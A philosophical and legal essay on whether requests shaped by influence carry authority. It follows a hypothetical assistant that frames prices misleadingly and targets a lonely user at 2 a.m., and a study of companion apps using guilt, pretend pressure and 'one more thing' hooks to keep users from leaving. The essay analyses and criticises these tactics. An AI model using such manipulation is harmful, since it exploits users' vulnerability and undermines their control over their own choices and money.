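A negative test puts the burden of proof on whoever doubts a request. The assistant accepts a want unless it knows of a particular influence that disqualifies it, so it could never refuse a request just because it doesn't know how the want was formed. This partly answers the worry that an AI allowed to reject wants because of their history could refuse anything. However, the company that trains the assistant could still write a self-serving list of disqualifying influences.

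Another objection is that people rarely reflect on ordinary wants. Somebody who asks for the salt has no second-order volition about it, and an assistant that waited for one would be useless. The theories can allow for this, since Frankfurt's later answer requires only that the person feel no resistance, and Christman's original conditions cover people who wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention. Weimer also draws on the philosopher Richard Arneson, who held that autonomous people may never need to review their plans but must be ready to if disturbing evidence turns up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason for keeping the standard this low. Basic autonomy protects people from having others run their lives for their own good, so any plausible account of it must cover most adults.

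The drawback of these answers is that they depend heavily on what the person would have thought. An assistant can only guess at that, and often the person can't be sure either.

### Learning to love jazz

The alignment researcher Nora Ammann applies the historical view to AI in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*. AI systems increasingly affect what people come to value, so Ammann argues that their designers need to distinguish legitimate changes in values from illegitimate ones. As with the legitimacy of a government, the legitimacy of a change depends on the process behind it, not on whether the new values are good.

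Ammann's main examples are two people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something valuable, so he spends several weeks listening attentively until he appreciates the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to make its members love it. Unlike Elsa, Daniel directed his own change and could have stopped at any point. Ammann therefore proposes that the legitimacy of a change depends on how far people determine the process themselves and can slow, halt or redirect it. A third example, Finley, lies in between. A recommendation system shows Finley many videos about the joys of jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley had no earlier interest in jazz, and the company's commercial incentives influenced what the system recommended.

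Ammann's proposal has a practical advantage over Christman's original test. A designer can't easily find out what a user would have resisted, but can give the user a way to stop. A streak reminder with an obvious off switch leaves Dana more control over her habit than one she has to search the settings to turn off.

Some worthwhile changes may not let a person correct course partway through. A reader of Ammann's essay compared them to crossing a hanging bridge on which it would be dangerous to stop halfway. A person might endorse such a change both before and after it. Ammann saw the appeal of this argument but doubted that anyone could know in practice what a person's wiser self would accept. Ammann would even reject a button that magically made everyone in the world peaceful, unless it worked through a process that people could back out of. Requiring such a process could mean giving up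 a great deal, but the requirement seems reasonable if the alternative is to trust whoever holds the button.

Ammann also argues that AI systems must not prevent legitimate change. A society that kept people from pursuits that might change their values would deny them part of the freedom to shape their own lives, and an AI system could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. In one example, George asks an assistant to suggest a new hobby. If the assistant considers only the values he already seems to have, or tries to make him more predictable, he may never discover something he would have come to care about. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that explicit measures narrow people's attention. For example, students and teachers who focus on grade averages may lose sight of curiosity and wisdom.

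The point about blocking change limits what an assistant can infer from a surprising request. If it doubted Dana's request because she had never shown interest in meditation, it would be holding her to the tastes she had last year. Daniel's interest in jazz would have looked out of character too. On the historical view, an assistant has reason to be wary of some ways of acquiring wants, but not to prefer old wants to new ones.

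### Where the verdicts on Dana differ

The endorsement view sorts Dana's five requests by whether she accepts the want behind each one, not by what influenced it. If she is glad that she wants to meditate, her request has authority even at 2 a.m. If she wishes the want would go away, the request lacks authority even when the assistant gave her only accurate prices. Dworkin's requirement matters when an influence affected her reflection as well as her desire. The late-night offer is the most likely example, because loneliness could have affected her approval too.

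On the historical view, the information and argument cases pass easily, since Dana would have little reason to resist true prices or an honest argument. The framing case is less clear. She might well have objected if she had noticed that the assistant showed her the price only as a saving. But she may already have wanted the app, in which case the framing removed a doubt about the cost rather than creating the want. Telling her the full price would largely fix the problem.

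The two views can lead to opposite conclusions about the nightly habit. Suppose Dana now loves her evening session but would have turned the reminders off at the start if she had understood their purpose. The endorsement view supports obeying her, while Christman's original conditions count against doing so. But her position is much like the pianist's, which suggests that the original conditions are too strict here. Under Christman's revised test, her request has authority if she can learn how the reminders worked and still feel that the want is hers.

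Even the historical theorists disagree about the 2 a.m. case. Suppose Dana is wholeheartedly pleased with her decision. She would probably have resisted if she had realised that the assistant chose that moment to make its offer because she had written that she was lonely, so her want fails Christman's original test. It probably passes Mele's, because she could shed it the next day. The assistant can leave this dispute unsettled that night, wait until morning, tell her why it made the offer when it did, and ask whether she still wants the app.

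If she says yes in the morning, her request no longer depends on how she felt at 2 a.m., and the endorsement view and Christman's revised test would both support buying the app. Her answer is good evidence because one late-night offer is unlikely to have changed the values she uses to judge the offer. If the assistant had spent months shaping those values, it would have acted more like Beth's dean, and her answer would be much weaker evidence.

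## The influence must not have been manipulative

The assistant read that Dana was lonely and answered with an offer. That much is easy to establish, while how she really feels about the app at 2 a.m. may be hard to know. Her request could therefore be judged by the assistant's conduct instead of her state of mind. On this position, a request shaped by outside influence has authority unless whoever shaped it manipulated the person into making it.

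This helps with cases like that of Beth, who had few of her old values left on which to base an objection. If conduct is what matters, the dean's scheme counts against her new requests no matter how completely it worked.

This condition depends on what counts as manipulation. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, but agree on little else about it. Defining it as wrongful influence wouldn't help, because an assistant would have to know which influences are wrong before it could tell which are manipulative. The best survey of the alternatives is Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, last revised March 2026). Noggle defends one of the competing accounts but openly acknowledges the counterexamples to it.

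### Hidden influence, trickery and pressure

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their definition fits gaslighting, in which one person makes another doubt her own judgement, since this rarely works on someone who can see it happening. But it doesn't fit nagging, which people commonly call manipulative, because a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the influence nor its purpose.

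It is also unclear what has to be hidden. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) points out that it could be the intended result, the psychological mechanism or how someone produced the message. If it is the last, all unlabeled AI-written text that influences a reader would be manipulative.

Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of an ideal. A belief can fall short by being false, and an emotion by not suiting the situation. Iago does this to Othello by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. Anne Barnhill adds that the result is typically not in the victim's interest. Defenders of the account disagree about whose ideals count. If the influencer's own ideals count, as Noggle held, someone who spreads panic that he sincerely feels isn't manipulating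 anyone.

Peer pressure is the standard counterexample to the view that manipulation requires trickery. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Taylor, who hates drinking but lives in a hard-drinking fraternity because the city is expensive. He drinks because he feels he has to in order to keep his room. He may be right, in which case nobody has tricked him.

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King had already described this kind of manipulation in 1986. In their example, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that she needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. She could have refused, so this isn't coercion, but refusing would have been awkward. Their account fits Taylor well but Iago poorly, since Iago puts no pressure on Othello. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

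Joel Rudinow more or less combined the two accounts in 1978, when he defined manipulation as influencing people by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness. His definition covers far more cases but doesn't explain what those cases have in common. In 2025 Noggle suggested that they are all ways of inducing mistakes, because pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement. Taylor's case is a problem for this too, as he may have sensibly judged that a cheap room is worth a few unpleasant evenings. Shlomo Cohen, in *An Elusive Concept* (2025), suspects that no definition will succeed.

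On Massimo Renzo's more ambitious 2025 account, manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they do something they lack good reason to do, or do the right thing for the wrong reason. The victim still reasons, but that reasoning now serves the manipulator's ends. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin 2014) gives an example that fits this description well. A candidate who privately doubts that God exists quotes Scripture at rallies, and religious voters infer that he is like them. His plan depends on their ability to draw that inference.

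Another of Gorin's examples is harder for Renzo to explain. Jacques is convinced that without God he would have no reason to live. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, presents him with the best arguments for atheism, hoping that Jacques will kill himself, and Jacques does. Gorin considers this manipulation, although James gave his cousin only good arguments and left him to think them over. Renzo could reply that Jacques had strong reasons to live that James meant him to overlook. That may be true, but the reply requires a view about which reasons a person really has, and Noggle thinks Renzo's approach is hard to assess until someone supplies such a view.

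### The surgeon's choice of words

Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that 90% of people survive it than when they hear that 10% die. Suppose a surgeon thinks her patient ought to have the operation, so she mentions only the survival rate.

If manipulation is hidden influence, she has probably manipulated him, because he knows what she said but not how her wording affected him. She put no pressure on him. It is less clear whether she tricked him. He believes nothing false, but Noggle's ideals also apply to attention, and she may have led him to think too little about dying. On Renzo's account, the answer depends on whether she meant to stop him weighing the risk properly.

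Gorin describes a doctor who uses the same effect in the opposite direction. Ms Jackson is ninety, probably has less than six months to live, and insists on an expensive treatment for a condition other than the one killing her. Her doctor thinks the treatment would be futile and should go to someone else. He tells her that 10% of patients don't survive it, and she decides it is too risky. The statistic is true, and the doctor didn't create the bias he uses. But Ms Jackson wants every chance of a longer life, and by her own standards she should have kept insisting. Gorin contrasts her with a severely depressed patient whose doctor uses framing to help him reach a decision that fits his considered judgement. Gorin counts both doctors' framing as manipulation, though only Ms Jackson's doctor works against what his patient cares about.

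The surgeon might reply that she had to say something. If she gives only one figure, she has chosen a frame, and if she gives both, one still has to come first. Defenders of nudges, subtle influences designed to improve people's choices without coercing them, often argue this way. They argue, for example, that a cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level, so it isn't manipulative to put the salad there.

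Noggle answers with a story about a crowded subway car. Jones is on his way to a job interview and can't avoid bumping into other passengers. One of them is a rival for the job, and Jones bumps him out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse this bump. Similarly, people are always subject to some accidental framing, but that doesn't entitle anyone to frame things in order to steer them.

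The story shows that inevitability isn't a general excuse, but Jones could have stood still, an option the surgeon lacks. Once she knows about framing, she knows the likely effect of whatever she says first. She can weaken that effect, for instance by giving both figures and asking the patient to explain the risk back to her. If she skips this because the 90% alone will get her the answer she wants, she can no longer excuse herself on the grounds that every statement has a frame. An assistant has even less excuse, since it could have added one line showing Dana the full price beside the saving.

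### When nobody intended it

Most of these accounts describe something a manipulator is trying to do. The surgeon and Iago both have a purpose, but philosophers disagree about whether a language model has any intentions. Even if it does, finding out what they are would be difficult.

Noggle's survey includes the example of an algorithm that tries out different notifications and screen layouts and keeps those that increase some target behaviour, such as purchases. Software like this might start sending offers to lonely people at 2 a.m. even though nobody at the company thought of it. If a salesman had come up with the idea, most people would call it manipulation. If manipulation requires an intention, the software didn't manipulate anybody. Some philosophers instead say that it manipulated people in a looser sense, or hold its designers responsible for not taking enough care.

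Klenk objects to the trickery account partly because it requires an intention that generative AI may lack. He also thinks it misdescribes people. A cafeteria manager who puts salad at eye level wants the children to eat salad, not to choose badly. If they pick their lunch for no good reason, that is only a side effect. Klenk therefore defines manipulation as choosing a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons to the person being influenced. Manipulation in this sense can be unintentional.

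This seems a good standard for designers. If a company rewarded its system only for sales, it built in the kind of indifference that Klenk describes, whether or not the system has a mind. The standard works less well as a test of requests. Klenk counts it as manipulation when a politician who doesn't care about the environment wins votes with good arguments for protecting it. Voters might resent this politician, but they still have good reasons for what they asked for. Likewise, if the assistant gave Dana a sound argument for the yearly plan only because such arguments sell, that motive doesn't make the argument or her request any worse.

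### What an informed person would endorse

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) proposes that a statement is manipulative if it tends to move someone's choice further from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. Under these conditions, she has been shown all the publicly available information relevant to the choice and has had enough time to think, given how hard the choice is. This definition does not depend on the manipulator's mental state.

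The conditions are only semi-ideal because Tarsney doesn't assume that the informed person reasons well or draws the right conclusions from what she has seen. Researchers could therefore put people in roughly these conditions and find out what they think, without first deciding what it would be rational to want. The informed person acts as an adviser to her actual self. An AI's statement is manipulative if it tends to move her from the option she would have chosen without it to one that her informed self would regard as worse.

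Tarsney wants to avoid paternalism. If manipulation were judged by what is actually good for people, an AI could exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise to get them to the gym. His own test doesn't wholly prevent this. If someone would endorse exercising anyway, the exaggeration moves her towards that choice, so it isn't manipulative, though it is still deceptive under his parallel test for beliefs. A guilt trip that contained no falsehoods and got her to the gym might pass both tests.

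He accepts that the test concerns where people end up and not how they got there. People often follow trustworthy advice without deliberating, and he sees nothing wrong with that. By contrast, *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) treats deception as harmful in itself because it always bypasses a person's rational decision-making.

Under Tarsney's test, the surgeon should use whichever wording brings patients' choices closest to those they would make if they knew both figures and had time to think. For Ms Jackson, that is presumably the survival rate.

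To run the test properly, evaluators would have to compare what people choose without the AI, what they choose after hearing from it, and what they endorse once informed, across many people and many kinds of choice. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model, and calls it unrealistic at scale. He suggests training separate AI systems to flag misleading statements and add context. But a rough version is easy for one small purchase, since Dana needs only the full price, the trial results and a night to think it over.

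### Saying goodbye to a companion app

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. These apps offer friendship, romance or support from an artificial character, and many earn more if users stay longer.

The researchers first audited six popular apps. On each app, the language model GPT-4o played the user in 200 short conversations and ended each one by saying goodbye. Two of the researchers then classified the apps' replies to the goodbyes. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none, so companies can evidently build these products without such replies. The percentages depend on the researchers' own categories, which they developed from the same replies. The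 most common category was making users feel that they were leaving too soon, and it includes remarks that many friends also make, such as "You're leaving already?"

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 people talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot named Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie gave each of them one of six replies, and they could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

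| Jessie's reply | Further messages (average) | Further time (average) |
|---|---|---|
| A plain, friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| It exists only for the user and needs them to stay | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| The user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| The user can't leave without giving an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| It grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| It wants to say one more thing first | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

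Curiosity kept people talking when they heard that Jessie had one more thing to say, and anger led people to send more messages after each of the five manipulative replies. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in about three-quarters of them the person had repeated that they wanted to go. In a further experiment, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

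No simple definition of manipulation covers all of these replies. A chatbot that claims to exist only for one user says something false to cause guilt, which is trickery. The grabbed arm is pretend pressure. The promise of one more thing, which was the most effective tactic, needn't be false, and the user loses nothing by ignoring it. The promise is in plain view, though its purpose may not be. When 1,137 other people read one of these exchanges, they rated the promise as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, but they were no more inclined to give up the app, complain about it or want the company sued.

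Tarsney's test depends on whether people would have endorsed staying. Their repeated attempts to leave suggest that many wouldn't have, but the experiment didn't measure whether they were glad to have stayed. The audit also can't show whether anyone intended the apps' replies, because De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the replies came from developers' instructions or emerged in training. Intent matters on Noggle's 1996 account but not on Tarsney's.

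When Jessie mentioned having one more thing to say, people often typed something like "Sure, what is it?" Jessie had shaped that request seconds earlier by holding something back. But refusing to answer would only tease them further, so Jessie should say the one thing and let them leave.

### Dana's five requests

Several of the accounts require an intention, so assume that Dana's provider designed all five influences to sell subscriptions. The accounts then give these answers to whether the assistant manipulated her:

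| Account | Information | Argument | Framing | Habit | 2 a.m. offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Trickery | No | No | Unclear | Unclear | Probably |
| Pressure | No | No | No | Slightly | No |
| Deception or playing on a weakness | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interfering with her response to reasons | No | No | Probably | Unclear | Probably |

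The habit case is unclear because Dana can see the reminders but may not see why they work. They may also lead her to care more about the streak than about meditating, though some people install such apps for that push. Surprisingly, the pressure account implies that the late offer was not manipulative, because declining it carried no penalty. The offer seems wrong because it used her loneliness, and Rudinow's definition describes that best because it refers to weakness.

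For Klenk and Tarsney, the same type of influence can be manipulative in one case and not in another. Klenk would say any of the five could be manipulative if the provider cared only about what sells. For Tarsney, it depends on whether Dana would endorse the purchase once she was informed and had thought about it. Even the 2 a.m. offer isn't manipulative if she would. Accurate prices and trial results could be manipulative if she wouldn't, for example because the assistant had picked the one favourable trial out of ten.

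### Whether manipulation voids a request

If the assistant manipulated Dana at 2 a.m., it could have wronged her and still be bound by her request. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation invalidates consent, so Ms Jackson's refusal wouldn't be valid. Whether manipulation also invalidates promises is more contentious. If a man makes his friend feel guilty until she promises to help him move house, she might think that she ought to turn up anyway, but that he has no right to hold her to it.

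Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation has much to do with autonomy. Manipulators usually rely on their victims to choose, so they haven't taken the choice away, and she thinks that much ordinary manipulation, including some in courtship, is benign. If she is right, Dana's request is still hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers the reply that false beliefs and pressure make people worse at getting what they have chosen to pursue, which is a loss of autonomy of some kind. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. On her view, calling the 2 a.m. offer manipulative doesn't show that it was wrong unless someone can identify the right it infringed, such as a right that the assistant not use what Dana confided to sell her things.

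Consent and promises may differ because they protect different people. Consent protects the person who gives it, so whoever obtains it badly should bear the loss, while a promise gives the other party something to rely on. Dana's request also includes permission to spend her money, and manipulation threatens that permission most. This would explain why Jessie can answer "Sure, what is it?" with a clear conscience, while a purchase based on the 2 a.m. offer is troubling. How a request was obtained matters more when it permits someone to do more to the person who made it.

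Even so, charm and flattery are too common for every trace of manipulation to void a permission. An assistant also shouldn't conclude that someone manipulated Dana just because the purchase looks foolish. It needs evidence about what that person did. Sarah Skwire accused two economists of this mistake, saying they called sales practices manipulative because they thought the customers' choices were irrational. She also detected contempt for poorer people in that judgment.

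In the framing case and the 2 a.m. case, the assistant has that evidence about itself, and it can ask Dana for permission again. But the new question also influences her, so it has to meet the same standard. If the assistant asks her at breakfast whether she still wants her discount, it has again presented the price only as a saving.

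## It matters who did the shaping and what they gained

Suppose a friend had messaged Dana at 2 a.m., learned she was lonely and talked her into buying the meditation app. She would make the same request in the same mood, but the assistant would have had no part in producing it and nothing to gain from it. Many people would let the assistant buy the app in that case, but object to it acting on a want that its own provider had created to earn a share of the price. On this view, a shaped request can have authority over one party but not another, depending on who did the shaping and what they gained.

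English courts have applied a version of this idea for more than two hundred years. Under the doctrine of undue influence, people can undo gifts and contracts because of how someone got them to agree.

### How the intention was produced

In Huguenin v Baseley (1807), a widow gave property to a clergyman and his family after he had taken over managing her affairs. She meant to make the gift, but Lord Eldon thought this left open "how the intention was produced", and he set the gift aside.

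The modern law comes from *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), a decision of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading opinion, began by accepting that people try to influence one another all the time. He said courts should step in only when someone has used means that make it unfair to treat the resulting consent as an expression of free will. He thought circumstances varied too widely for a more exact test.

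Some cases involve open pressure, such as threats. In others, one person abuses another's trust or dependence, and may not need to say anything improper. Lord Nicholls gave the example of a Victorian father, short of money, whose inexperienced children put up their future inheritance as security for his mortgage debts. The father never came to court. The judge had no direct evidence that he had pressed them, but inferred it from their relationship and ruled against him.

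Persuasion is lawful. Radcliffe Chambers' *Undue Influence and Duress* (2019) quotes a Victorian judge who held that pressure becomes undue when it overpowers someone's will "without convincing the judgment". By that test, an honest argument that convinces Dana is not undue pressure.

### From trust to proof

People can rarely prove what passed between them in private, so judges reason in steps:

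1. The person who complains shows that they placed trust in the other party, or that the other party had gained some ascendancy over them.
2. They show that the transaction calls for explanation, because ordinary motives don't readily account for it.
3. The other party must then produce evidence that the person acted freely.
4. Independent advice is the usual evidence, though it isn't always enough.

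Judges presume influence in some relationships, including solicitor and client or doctor and patient. They don't presume it between husband and wife, and customers don't normally trust their bank enough to meet the test. But other relationships can qualify. Someone who consults an AI assistant every day about money and sleep might well trust it as much as they would a solicitor.

The doctrine requires a transaction that calls for explanation. Without that requirement, as Lord Nicholls pointed out, judges would have to suspect every Christmas present from a child to a parent and every client's agreement to pay a solicitor's reasonable fees. The more the person stands to lose, the better the explanation has to be.

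Allcard v Skinner (1887) is the classic example. English law had long been concerned with clergy pressing their followers for gifts, according to Allen (2022), in *Law and Religion in the Commonwealth*. Miss Allcard joined an Anglican sisterhood in 1871, gave it almost everything she had and left in 1879. The Spectator reported after the trial that she was unusually intelligent and had taken good advice, though not from a lawyer. The Court of Appeal still thought she had been entitled to reclaim what remained of the money, because ordinary motives didn't explain so large a gift and the sisterhood's rules required her to obey its superior and discouraged her from consulting outsiders. She lost because she waited about six years after leaving to sue.

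A letter that summer in The Spectator, headed *Allcard v. Skinner*, pointed out that the judges hadn't stopped anyone from obeying a religious superior, but had only declined to treat the obedience as irrevocable. The gift was voidable, meaning that it stood until the giver chose to undo it. An assistant that followed this approach, which is gentler than refusal, would carry out a doubtful request where it could and make sure the person could get their money back.

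Lloyds Bank v Bundy (1974) was an exceptional case in which a customer did trust his bank enough for a court to intervene. According to the judgment on BAILII, a free legal database, a bank official brought already completed forms to an elderly father. The forms used his house, worth about £10,000, to secure £11,000 of his son's company's debts. The father said that he was fully behind his only son, and signed on the spot. His loyalty was real, but he had no independent advice, because the only adviser in the room worked for the bank, which gained from the transaction. The Court of Appeal set the transaction aside.

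Even good advice may not free someone from another person's influence, since she can fully understand a gift she is making and still be under that influence. For most adults, though, Lord Nicholls thought it was enough for someone with no stake in the outcome to explain the consequences clearly. The adviser doesn't have to approve of the decision. A client may make a financially unwise choice for her own reasons, and her solicitor should refuse to continue only if it is glaringly obvious that someone is grievously wronging her.

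### When somebody else did the influencing

Most of the appeals in Etridge came from wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' business debts. Any misuse of influence would have been the husband's, but the bank was trying to take the house. Judges had traditionally held the wife to her agreement with the bank unless the bank knew what the husband had done. Her signature could therefore bind her to the bank even if her husband could not have relied on it.

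The rule protects someone who paid in good faith, but a recipient who paid nothing has a much weaker claim. A 1989 Alberta judgment, quoted in Alexi's *What is the burden of undue influence against a volunteer*, cites Huguenin for the principle that a recipient who paid nothing can't keep the benefit. The judgment applies that principle where people other than the recipient had exerted the influence.

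A case called O'Brien had already extended the traditional rule in the 1990s, so that a bank could lose its security if it ought to have known that something was wrong. In Etridge, the House of Lords simplified the trigger by putting the bank "on inquiry" whenever one partner offers to guarantee the other's debts. The bank must then take reasonable steps to see that the wife understands the risk. Usually a solicitor meets her without her husband, explains that she could lose her home, tells her that the decision is hers alone and checks that she wants to go ahead. Despite the phrase "on inquiry", the bank doesn't have to inquire into anything. Lord Nicholls thought that many wives would be outraged if asked whether their husbands had pressured them, and that their answers would prove little.

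This partly answers the worry that an assistant that cares where a want came from would have to pry. The bank protects the wife without finding out why she agreed. The Lords admitted that some pressured wives will sign anyway, but thought that only a ban on such guarantees could prevent it.

In *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025), the UK Supreme Court had to decide how much of a loan must be for someone else's benefit before a bank has to take these steps. A couple had borrowed £384,000 together, including £39,500 to pay off the man's car loan and credit card. The trial judge found that he had unduly influenced his partner, but three courts in turn held that the bank had no reason to suspect it, because the loan as a whole looked like a joint one. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that any more than trivial sum that pays one borrower's debts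 is enough to require the steps, because the lender can see it on the face of the transaction and doesn't have to weigh the couple's purposes.

The ethics of consent raises a similar problem when a third party lies. Suppose a patient agrees to have a harmless mole removed because her sister has invented a family history of skin cancer, and the surgeon doesn't know about the lie. If valid consent depends on what the patient understands, hers is as defective as it would be if the surgeon had lied, and he operates without real permission, though nobody could blame him. But if consent depends on how the two people treat each other, he has treated her fairly and her complaint is only against her sister. Defenders of this second view have to explain why the same misunderstanding matters less when someone other than the surgeon caused it, even though the same thing is done to the patient's body.

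The two accounts agree that if the surgeon learns of the lie before he operates, he must tell the patient and ask again. He would lose very little by doing so, whereas a bank that has already lent the money could lose a great deal. An assistant that hasn't yet placed an order is more like the surgeon, so it can't rely heavily on a rule that exists to protect lenders.

### What an agent must disclose

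A bank is on the other side of the deal from the wife, but Dana's assistant acts for Dana. The assistant is therefore more like an agent in the legal sense, someone who represents another person under that person's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the American rules. They apply to persons, so software isn't itself an agent, though the company behind it might be. The rules are still a useful model for designers.

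An agent must follow the principal's lawful instructions and act loyally for the principal's benefit. It may not take a material benefit from a third party for a transaction it handles, or use the principal's confidential information for its own purposes. The confidentiality rule provides a legal basis for the right needed under Gibert's view of the 2 a.m. offer.

Section 8.06 allows an agent to do these things if the principal consents. The agent must act in good faith, disclose every material fact that it knows or should know would affect the principal's judgement, and otherwise deal fairly. The consent must also concern a specific act, or a type of act the principal could reasonably expect. Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine* describes a disloyal act as cleansed by knowing, uncoerced assent after full disclosure.

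Consent counts only if it was actually given. DeMott, the Restatement's chief drafter, explains in *Defining agency and its scope* (2015) that an agent can't defend itself by showing that the principal would have agreed if asked, or even that the principal benefited from the deal. Otherwise agents would be tempted to act disloyally and hope for a good result. The English Court of Appeal took a similar view of a husband who obtained his wife's consent by fraud. According to Litigation Letter's *Undue influence*, the court saw no reason why he should escape by proving that she would have signed anyway.

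A principal can also approve an act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. Under section 4.06 of the Restatement, people aren't bound by a ratification if they lacked material facts and didn't realise it. If they know they lack some facts and approve anyway, they take the risk. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction for American juries, requires a conscious decision made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events".

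DeMott's *Ratification* describes a lawyer who settled an injured driver's claim for $25,000 without his client's permission and ran off with the money. The client recovered the same sum from a fund for victims of dishonest lawyers, and the other driver's insurer argued that by taking it he had approved the settlement. The court refused to assume this, because nothing he signed explained that taking the payment would have that effect. Similarly, if Dana uses the app happily for a month without knowing that her assistant earned a commission, that doesn't show she approved of it.

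### Who was behind the request

If the assistant shaped what Dana wants, it can't claim not to know about the influence, because it took part in the conversation and may have a record of what it said and when. Agency law then requires it to tell her anything in that record that would matter to her decision, along with any payment that depends on her answer. For a small purchase, this might take two sentences. If months of conversation had led her to leave her savings to the provider, disclosure wouldn't be enough, and she would need advice from someone else.

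When the provider or a paying advertiser did the shaping, the assistant might not know about it, since the provider could have arranged the campaign through another department. The assistant still shouldn't count as an innocent third party, because a company could then keep it uninformed and rely on whatever requests followed. In Etridge, the Lords refused to attribute the solicitor's knowledge to the bank because the solicitor advised the wife and owed duties to her alone. An assistant that also sells for its provider doesn't have that independence, so the provider should have to tell the assistant what it knows.

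Sometimes nobody will know who shaped a request or what they gained. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop where thirty experts discussed assistants assembled from one company's model, another's plug-ins and a third's search tools. It can be hard to tell afterwards who controlled a decision. A plug-in could, for example, rank hotels by commission without the model's developer knowing. Detailed logs would help to trace responsibility, but Jenkins and colleagues warn that the logs could become a form of surveillance.

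When an unrelated party, such as a friend or a newspaper, has shaped a request, the assistant has no reason to hesitate unless it has notice of something wrong. Suppose Dana pastes in messages from a man she met online, who says he loves her and needs her savings by tonight, and asks the assistant to send the money. The request appears to benefit someone else, and the assistant has seen him pressure her. Much like the solicitor, it should explain what she could lose, make clear that she can say no, and ask her again when he isn't messaging her. If the fraud is glaringly obvious, it should decline to send the money.

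### The same mind, a different shaper

A critic can object that none of this concerns Dana. If a charity's assistant and a company's assistant sent her the same offer at 2 a.m., word for word, she would form the same want in the same way, even if only the company earned anything from the sale. If the want is hers when the charity sends the offer, it is hard to see how the company's profit could make it less hers.

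Sheehan (2018), in *Defendant-sided unjust factors*, bases undue influence on the abuse of deferential trust that someone placed in the defendant. Sheehan explains that the legal scholar Peter Birks called such claims "defendant-sided" because the defendant has to have done something. Defenders of the view can therefore accept that Dana's want is equally hers in both cases. The cases differ in whether a particular party may treat her request as a reason to take her money. The same may be true of a promise won by a guilt trip, which the person who applied the guilt has no right to insist on.

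The law also treats well-meaning shapers less leniently than the objection assumes. Miss Allcard's superior kept none of the money for herself, and the judges accepted that it went to the sisterhood's charitable work, but her position of command was enough. A charity's assistant that came to direct Dana's life for her own good could be in the same position, and the charity's lack of profit wouldn't excuse it.

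Gain still matters, partly as evidence, because an adviser who earns nothing has less reason to leave out the unfavourable trial or choose a weak moment. It also matters for deterrence, since a company that can't keep the proceeds of an improper offer has less reason to make one. But the critic is right that neither point shows the company's offer harmed Dana's judgement more than the charity's did. An account of whose want it is would have to rest on something other than gain.

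### Every commercial assistant has an interest

Dana's provider wants her to keep paying for the assistant, so it gains a little from every answer that pleases her. If any interest on the provider's part were enough to undermine a request's authority, no commercial assistant could follow anyone's requests.

In agency law, this depends on what the principal could reasonably expect. DeMott describes a photographer specialising in babies who sued her picture agency for taking on other photographers' pictures of babies. She lost because picture agencies have to offer their customers a choice, and she had known how the business worked. Courts have also separated the interests of a firm from those of the person doing the work. In New York, an estate agency may represent rival buyers of the same house through different employees, but one employee who acts for both must tell them and get their consent,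 because that employee can't get the best price for each.

The same reasoning suggests asking whether the provider gains more if Dana says yes to this particular purchase than if she says no. A provider that charges a flat monthly fee for the assistant usually doesn't, but one that earns a commission on the meditation app does, and the commission should be disclosed. The test isn't perfect, because a provider could train its assistant to encourage requests that keep people subscribed, and that interest wouldn't be visible in any single request.

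Consent to a known business model also has limits. DeMott borrows an example from the law of assault, in which someone who agrees to a fist fight hasn't agreed to have a finger bitten off. Even if Dana knows that her assistant carries advertising, she hasn't necessarily agreed to let it choose when to show her ads based on how lonely she sounds.

A simpler way out for providers is to write the conflict into their terms of service. DeMott shows that an agent and principal can agree to put some conduct outside the agent's role, and that such an agreement can hold even if the agent withheld material facts. Auction houses have used terms like this to cancel sales against the wishes of the sellers they represent. Travellers who bid for hotel rooms on Priceline complained that the company secretly kept the difference between their bids and the lower price it paid, but this could be disloyal only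 if Priceline was their agent. A designer who borrows the law's standard of loyalty should probably leave this exception out, because few people read the terms.

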